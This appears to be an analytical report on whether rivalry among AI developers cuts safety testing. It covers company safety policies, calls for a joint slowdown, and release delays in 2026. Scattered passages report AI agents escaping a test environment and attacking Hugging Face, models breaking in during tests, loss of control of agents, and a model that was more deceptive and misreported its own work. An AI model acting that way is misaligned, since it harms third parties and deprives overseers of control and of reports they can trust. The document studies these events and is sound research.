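| Unexposed products | 30 | 24 | −6 |

Testing of the unexposed products fell by 6 days, which shows how much testing would have shrunk anyway because of automation or a general squeeze on staff. Testing of the exposed products fell by 12 days, so 12 − 6 = 6 days, or half of that fall, is attributable to the rival. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

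The calculation assumes that without the launch, testing of exposed products would also have fallen by six days, so its estimate of the rival's effect could be too high or too low. If automated tests work especially well for coding models, testing of those models might have fallen by ten days anyway, and the rival would account for only two. Alternatively, the developer might have responded to the launch by moving testers from speech to coding. If that move caused two of the six days lost on speech models, the general decline was only four days, and the rival's effect on coding models was eight.

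Earlier data can make the assumption more or less believable, though nobody can test it directly. If testing times for coding and speech models had been falling at the same rate for a year before the launch, a sudden difference afterwards is more likely to be due to the rival. If testing times for coding models were already falling faster, the comparison is unreliable. The researcher should also decide which products count as exposed before looking at the testing times, perhaps by checking how many of a product's customers also use the rival's.

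Testing times vary for many reasons, so a difference could also be due to chance. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 5 days across releases. The comparison combines four averages, so with n independent releases behind each one, its standard error is √(4 × 5²/n), or 10/√n days. With one release in each group, the standard error is 10 days, and a 6-day difference could easily be due to chance. With 25 in each group, it falls to 2 days, and a 6-day difference would be hard to explain by chance. Four groups of 25 require 100 releases, more than any one developer is likely to have, so a researcher would need comparable records from several companies.

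### Cuts that never reach the news

Most of the cases above became public because somebody was alarmed enough to tell a journalist. A developer that keeps to its testing plan after a rival's launch doesn't make the news, so we can't tell from the published cases how often a rival's launch leads to cuts in testing.

News reports can even suggest an effect where none exists. In another invented example, developers make 100 releases, half of them in the month after an important rival launch and half at other times. They cut testing for ten releases in each half, so rival launches make no difference. But a cut that fits a story about a race attracts more interest, and journalists learn about eight of the ten that follow a rival's launch and only two of the other ten. Readers will see ten cuts, eight of them after a rival's launch, and will probably conclude that rival launches lead developers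 to cut testing.

Fear among employees causes the opposite error. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the press may report fewer cuts at OpenAI even if the company makes just as many. A researcher who compared the number of leaks before and after October 2026 could then wrongly conclude that testing had improved.

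### What courts and disclosure laws can add

Lawsuits can force companies to produce documents they would never publish. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and reports that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, and the complaint's opening doesn't link the alleged haste to any rival's launch, so it is at least as good evidence of neglecting danger to others as it is of racing.

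The lawsuit might eventually provide better evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If a court orders the company to hand over dated test plans, researchers may be able to see whether those plans changed after a competitor's launch. That evidence would still come from a company that the state chose to sue because something had gone wrong.

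Disclosure laws will produce more regular data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

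California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators, by the time they release a new frontier model. A report three months late, like the one for GPT-4o, would now break the law if the model were covered. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. Unless counting later rounds of training, as the law does, puts such models over the threshold, many important releases could escape the requirement. A developer could then argue, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that its model is not a frontier model, and be legally correct.

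None of these duties requires a developer to publish how many days of testing it had planned before a rival moved. Published frameworks describe general rules, and incident reports record what went wrong afterwards. Whistleblower protections may encourage more people to report cuts, although California's were already in force when Korbak et al. described their former colleagues' fear. Auditors in Illinois might see internal schedules, but they will check whether a company followed its own rules, and a company can greatly shorten its tests without breaking a loosely written rule.

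A voluntary survey could fill part of the gap more quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, includes a questionnaire for companies with six questions about external testing before release. The institute could also ask for the planned and actual dates of each test, when the company last changed the plan, and why. Companies could refuse to answer or give flattering reasons, but outside testers could confirm at least some of the dates.

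## Company policies and statements that depend on what rivals do

A developer that responded only to technical opportunity would have little reason to mention competitors in its safety rules. It would weigh what its model could earn against the harm the model could do, and would reach the same decision whether its rivals were careful or reckless. A developer that says it will do something if its rivals do is describing its own rival effect.

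Release dates and testing times show only what a developer did, whereas a conditional policy also describes what it would do if its rivals behaved differently. But a company may not follow its policy, and may have written it for other reasons.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to put strong safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if another frontier developer releases a model this dangerous in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*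 (2025), gives four conditions for doing so.

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A developer might want this exception even if it cared only about public safety. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a biological weapon, and that OpenAI's full safeguards would stop 95 of them while weaker ones would stop 80. If no other model can help, weakening the safeguards raises the number who get help from 5 to 20. But if a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can get help whatever OpenAI does. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards without making anyone less safe, and it might win back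 customers who dislike refusals.

In both cases OpenAI takes less care because of what a rival did, so both count toward the rival effect. Its motive would be easier to judge from which safeguards it relaxed. Refusing to help criminals is pointless if they can use a rival's unprotected model instead, but that model doesn't make OpenAI's own any less likely to escape human control. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards against losing control, competitive pressure would therefore be a much better explanation than public safety. The clause allows OpenAI to relax both kinds of safeguard.

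The fourth condition sets only a relative minimum. Suppose we could score protection from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet this condition. If the rival then fell to 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. Two developers that both followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, because the rule would not allow the less protective one to go lower. But one careless company could lower the minimum for everyone else. The main protection is therefore the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

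Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. There is no well-known case of OpenAI announcing an adjustment under the clause, but this is only weak evidence that rivals have had no effect, because OpenAI has not promised to announce when these considerations affect a decision.

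In the same framework, OpenAI attributed its faster releases to technical opportunity. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, with less training than before, and that it therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. It mentioned rivals as a reason it might lower its safeguards.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

The commitments in Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, depended on the capabilities of its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

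Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. It separates what Anthropic expects to do "regardless of what any other company does" from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Evidence about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
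| "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make this argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead fits the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger. The promise to match careful competitors resembles the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm holds back if it expects the other to do the same.

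The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would therefore have to delay the same model if its competitors were far behind or careful, but not if one of them were close and careless. This is a rival effect in the company's own words, though not a promise to go ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps all three commitments and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

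The two promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that the company may be close to the threshold. But the policy measures the doubling against an older baseline, from before AI contributed much to research.

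Even above the threshold, Anthropic may seldom have enough evidence to trigger the promises. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and is 80% confident, independently, that each can make a strong argument for safety. The probability that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is not strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. Developers' secrecy about their most advanced models makes this problem worse.

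Competitors could also influence Anthropic through what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add little danger given what other developers are doing. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the industry is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its policy requires it to explain in its next Risk Report how it compares with competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a researcher could check whether the argument appears more often as competitors catch up.

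### Why Anthropic changed its policy

*Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) quotes the explanation Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave TIME, that "with the rapid advance of AI" the company didn't feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan mentions both fast technical progress and competitors, though commentators have treated his statement as an admission of racing.

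The company's official explanation puts less weight on competitors. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest protections. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest of its security standards "currently not possible".

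A company with no rivals would also face unclear tests and impossible security standards, but it could wait until better tests and protections existed. These difficulties explain why Anthropic expected trouble meeting its old policy while continuing to develop AI, but not why it wanted to continue. In the new policy, Anthropic justifies continuing with what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

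Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue would be another reason to continue. When revenue grows that fast, keeping a promise to stop means giving up much more of it, so even a monopolist might have wanted to withdraw the promise. Anthropic also wrote, in both February and July, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for careless rivals rather than responding to one, so a study that looked for policy changes just after rivals' launches would miss this case.

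People who had taken the old commitments seriously criticized the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many of them, including a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member called the new policy more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

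The dispute matters for measuring rivalry because a literal reader of the 2023 policy would have concluded that Anthropic would pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic withdrew that commitment after less than two and a half years, before its models reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. The new conditional promises may not last longer than that one did.

### Google DeepMind's condition and its limits on publishing

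Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contains a similar condition. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless everyone applies them. This condition is less specific than OpenAI's clause or Anthropic's appendix because the company did not say what evidence would trigger a change, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google DeepMind had ever relied on it. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

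Limits on publishing research can also depend on rivals. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Google had already lost ground to OpenAI after publishing the transformer, so it had good reason to worry about helping competitors.

A company with no competitors would have much less reason to delay such papers, so the policy is good evidence that Google thinks a lead is worth protecting. It is not evidence that Google DeepMind develops AI faster or tests it less. Secrecy may even slow the industry down, because every developer has to rediscover what the others already know. If a company delays only papers on training methods, other developers slow down somewhat, but if it also delays safety research, everyone's models may become more dangerous. To check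 whether safety research is delayed too, researchers could compare how long safety papers and other papers took to appear before and after the policy changed.

Secrecy about risks is a related case. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. Since July 2026, it has required Anthropic to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff. The company attributed this to its growth and the sensitivity of some information, and did not mention competitors, but fear of leaks to a competitor would lead to the same rule.

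### The calls to slow down together

In 2026, people in the AI industry began asking for a joint slowdown. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps.

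| Step | Who has to act | Anthropic's position in September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access | Each company | It commits to this alone |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI | The industry, with government support | It wants others to join |
| Democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | It wants governments to act |

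Other leaders agreed almost at once. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk as replying "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

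This is close to what the racing explanation predicts, since a developer that hurries only because the technology is profitable should oppose a rule that slows everyone. Amodei's plan fits too, because Anthropic offered to let evaluators in on its own, which need not slow it down much, but wanted other companies to join it in limiting the pace. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Any slowdown delays some revenue, so he seems to have been more concerned about losing ground to competitors than about the delay.

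### Could the companies say this without meaning it?

A company can gain from endorsing a joint slowdown that it doesn't want, as long as the endorsement does little to make one more likely. Suppose the endorsement brings a reputational benefit worth $100 million, while an actual slowdown would cost the company $5 billion. The company gains if the endorsement makes a slowdown 1 percentage point more likely, an expected cost of $50 million, but loses if it makes one 4 points more likely, an expected cost of $200 million. When governments are close to acting, an endorsement is more likely to affect their decision, so it is better evidence that the company wants a slowdown.

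In September 2026 the US government did not seem close to imposing a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

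Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to slow down together with its rivals. A company driven by profit could sign it as easily as one trapped in a race, since neither had to slow down. The accord could still matter later if its audits help companies check on each other.

A company that wants to keep earning can also use its rivals as an excuse, because it sounds more responsible if it says that competitors leave it no choice. Anthropic's appendix offers a way to test this. If the company held a large lead with a highly capable model and still didn't wait, its appeal to competitors would look like an excuse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic was already winning the AI race in September and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a commercial lead is not enough to trigger the commitment to wait. Anthropic would need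 clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a similar model, and rivals' models have often arrived within weeks.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. A leader might want everyone to slow down so that it stays ahead, and large companies might welcome requirements that smaller ones can't afford. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who run Anthropic's main competitors, all supported a slower pace, though they should have objected if the only aim were to preserve Anthropic's lead. Their support could still be self-interested, because companies that are behind may hope to catch up while the leader waits, and all four companies could benefit from rules that keep out newcomers.

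The sudden agreement may also have come from a common shock. All four companies learned about the Hugging Face attack and could see AI speeding up its own development, and even a developer without rivals might have slowed down after such news. The condition that others slow down too is better evidence of a rival effect, because news about danger doesn't explain why a company would wait for them.

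A company might pause only if its rivals do too because it thinks pausing alone would achieve little, not because it fears losing customers. Anthropic takes this view in its policy. In Gan's model, a single lab's restraint does reduce the danger, but the model leaves out the influence and safety research that a careful developer might lose by falling behind. Both motives make the company's pace depend on its rivals, and both would give it a reason to support a binding agreement. They differ over precautions that work whatever rivals do, such as closer monitoring of the company's own models. A company worried only about public safety should take these without waiting for anyone.

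Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than endorsements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against a general pause but proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

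Amodei also describes rivalry that improves safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also says, in its announcement of version 3.0, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. Governments were asking for such policies at about the same time, so Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause. But if Amodei is right, a developer without rivals would take less care in some respects, and counting only the safety work lost to competition would overstate the harm.

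A promise with a definite trigger would be much more informative than general support for a slower pace. For example, OpenAI could promise to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research if Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the same. If both then agreed, OpenAI would have to wait or visibly break its word. Evaluators embedded at all three companies could check that each kept its promise. They could also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's appendix requires, which would make it harder for Anthropic to say it couldn't tell whether its commitments applied.

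## Delays and pauses in 2026 and how rivals responded

When one AI developer postpones a model, its competitors face a slower rival while their own chips and training methods stay roughly the same. A delay can therefore serve as a natural experiment. There were five well-documented delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

Competitors could respond to a delay by slowing down, because they no longer have to keep up, or by speeding up to win the customers who are waiting. Either response would mean that a rival's behavior affected their pace. If their pace doesn't change, technical opportunity explains it better. The delayed developer's conduct also matters, especially how much it gave up by delaying and whether it then rushed to catch up.

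### Why an imposed delay is more informative

Developers choose most delays themselves, which can hide the influence of rivals. In an invented example, a developer finds ten safety problems that would each take six weeks to fix, five while it is well ahead of its rivals and five while a rival is level with it. It delays a launch for four of the first five problems and for none of the second five. Someone who studied only the four delays might conclude that the developer wasn't racing, because it stopped willingly each time, even though the rival's position decided almost every case.

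A developer may also postpone a model because the model is poor, and then give safety as the reason.

A regulator can delay a developer even when it is level with its rivals and has an excellent product. An imposed delay is therefore better evidence than a voluntary one of how competitors respond and whether the delayed company hurries afterwards. But it can't show whether the company would have stopped on its own.

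| Delay | Who decided | What rivals did around that time | What the delayed developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, February to June | Anthropic | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Meta released Muse Spark, both in April | Made Mythos generally available in June |
| OpenAI is asked to stagger GPT-5.6, June | US government | Anthropic made Mythos generally available in June and disclosed security incidents in July | Restricted its own research after the Hugging Face attack in July |
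| OpenAI suspends some training, August | OpenAI, partly under its own rules | Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace on 12 September | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
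| Anthropic postpones its next training run, November | Anthropic | OpenAI proposed shared safety standards on 30 November | Plans to start in January 2027 |

### Mythos

Anthropic had the first models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them, while the company strengthened its safeguards against misuse by hackers. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting.

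In the same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A close competitor in this area had appeared within about eight months, and ordinary customers could use Mythos for only about four of them. The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts, however, because revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter even though Mythos was not on general sale for most of it. A company's own researchers can also still use a model that it keeps from customers.

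The April releases of GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark are weak evidence of how rivals responded to the delay, because rivals may not have known about it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei first disclosed in October that Mythos had existed since February. Before then, competitors may have known that access was limited without knowing how long the model had been ready.

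Anthropic was also ahead when it chose to delay Mythos. In the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, a racing developer takes more care when it is ahead, so the delay is weak evidence against a race.

### The request about GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would approve access customer by customer during this preview. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

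This is the closest of the five cases to an imposed delay, since the officials were worried about cyberattacks and not about OpenAI's place in the market. But they made the request because the model was so capable, and a very capable model might have changed competitors' plans even without the request. Competitors could also expect similar requests about their own next models. The request restricted only the release, so OpenAI could keep training.

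Anthropic opened Mythos to the public in the same month, but it had spent months preparing the safeguards, so the request to OpenAI probably didn't prompt the release. The case therefore provides little evidence, although it is the best one in principle. Comparing OpenAI's original launch plan with the dates on which each customer gained access would at least show how long the delay lasted.

### OpenAI's pause in August

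After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

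OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. That equals one to five hours of OpenAI's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The delay to research may have cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure.

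Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI was behind commercially when it paused. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at more than $11.5 billion and describes OpenAI's investors as disappointed. A company that feared its rivals above all would have been reluctant to stop then, so this pause is better evidence against an all-consuming race.

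However, Altman also said that the pause would affect later releases, not the next ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow the model's development. By then it had confirmed the critical rating and described stronger safeguards in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI may have met its own standard quickly, or it may have protected the launch that mattered most for competing with its rivals and delayed more distant research instead.

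刘 also reports a suspicion among online commentators that AI companies could use a safety pause to hide a training run that has gone badly. An outsider would struggle to tell such a pause from a genuine one. Another suggestion is that OpenAI paused because it was short of chips, since stopping a training run frees them for customers. By 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But that shortage followed Astra's release, so it can't explain a pause in August.

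Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause, too soon for the announcement to have much influenced how Google built it. Amodei's September call for a slower pace looks more like a response to the pause, but he may instead have been reacting to the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests in July, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

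### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had built to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Stanciuc reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive. It did not meet OpenAI's standards for staying within users' limits and reporting accurately on its own work. The news came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company would especially have wanted to show a new model.

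An agent that misreports its work is a bad product, so even a monopolist might have withheld it, although doing so looks costly. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared the agent with a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suggests that cancelling the launch was the least one should expect, not a sign of unusual restraint.

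OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That gap was about twice OpenAI's average between flagship models earlier in the year. OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended date.

SecureBio received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra four weeks after news of the cancellation, so OpenAI had probably started work on it beforehand or built it from the same base as GPT-6.1. The faults may have been easy to fix, or OpenAI may have hurried to recover lost time. SecureBio's completed tests are evidence against haste, but they covered biological weapons, not the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. To find out whether OpenAI had fixed those faults, a researcher would need both models' results on the same tests of honesty and obedience to limits.

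OpenAI seems to have been working on the problem. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its 5 November announcement of a specialised security model, it stressed that it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 six weeks after the cancellation. Earlier in 2026, it had released a flagship about every 29 days, so it would probably have released something in that period anyway. The release therefore doesn't show that Anthropic sped up to exploit OpenAI's trouble or that it slowed down.

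### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), it also postponed some product launches.

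Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait affects development directly, unlike the Mythos delay, which applied to customers.

Moving 100 specialists costs a company much more than endorsing a slower pace. But Anthropic chose a comfortable time to do it, since it had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and customers would not notice the postponement for months. It had also been paying high prices for short-term computing because it couldn't meet demand. Postponing a large training run may free chips for paying customers and offset some of the cost. A researcher could check whether the chips reserved for November went to customers or to safety research.

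Investors' reactions could help measure the rest of the cost. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If they fell relative to other technology companies' shares when Amodei announced the delay, that would suggest investors thought it expensive. The estimate would be rough, because the essay announcing the delay also proposed new legislation, which could have affected the share price too.

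OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Anthropic's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards but also wrote that competition "drives progress". Given the timing, OpenAI had probably written most of its essay before it saw Anthropic's announcement. A response to the announcement would take longer to appear. For example, OpenAI might also postpone a launch, or launch earlier to take advantage of Anthropic's delay.

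### Did outside pressure force the delays?

A company in a race can still stop when regulators, courts or its own accidents leave it little choice. If that is why the delays happened, they are weaker evidence against a race.

OpenAI was under considerable pressure: its agents had attacked another company, US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and California's attorney general was investigating. A second attack could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training. Even a company that cared only about beating its rivals might have decided that a short pause was the fastest way forward.

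California did not sue until November, so the lawsuit can't have caused the August pause or the September cancellation, although fear of a lawsuit might have. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its statement it named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The other was the evidence about Astra, which OpenAI said had not been involved in the attack. The company's rules would have required safeguards for Astra even without the attack, so the pressure probably explains only some of the delay.

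Anthropic was under less immediate pressure in November. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the postponement and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. But he had publicly called for a slower pace in September, and METR had since reported how much Anthropic's own development had sped up. Embarrassment over that contrast may have influenced the decision.

### The "race to the top"

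The delays also bear on the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that competition can make AI safer. Besides the pressure that recruits put on other companies, Amodei expects a careful company to influence its rivals by publishing safety methods they can adopt. It can also publish risk analyses that help the public hold the whole industry to account. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

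Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes in the race to the top therefore has a safety reason to keep up with rivals, and from outside this looks much like an ordinary race. Keeping up for this reason still counts toward the rival effect on speed as defined here.

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including the Mythos delay. The list also included Anthropic's strict limits on answering biology questions, which competitors sometimes use as a selling point against it. If that is accurate, customers also reward companies for being less strict, so competition pushes companies toward both stricter and looser limits.

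He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to 新智元, Calvin had listed Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its secret chip design team, Claude's 26% share of its research and development tasks, and changes to its safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would treat the same conduct at OpenAI as proof of greed. The dispute began with a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had backed. Critics objected that the bill would override stricter state laws and make it hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model.

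In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts parts of both accounts. He credits Anthropic with making substantial sacrifices to take some valuable steps, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. Counting the items on each list can't settle the argument, because each man chose examples that suited his case. Several of Calvin's examples are also ambiguous, since a company without rivals might buy computing power or design chips to serve its customers.

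A better test is whether other companies copy the sacrifices Anthropic makes. OpenAI slowed Astra over its cyber capabilities two months after Anthropic released Mythos with stronger cyber safeguards, which would fit a race to the top. But OpenAI was following a framework that dates from 2023, so it may have done the same without Anthropic's example. OpenAI also paused training three months before Anthropic postponed its own, so if either company set an example there, it was OpenAI.

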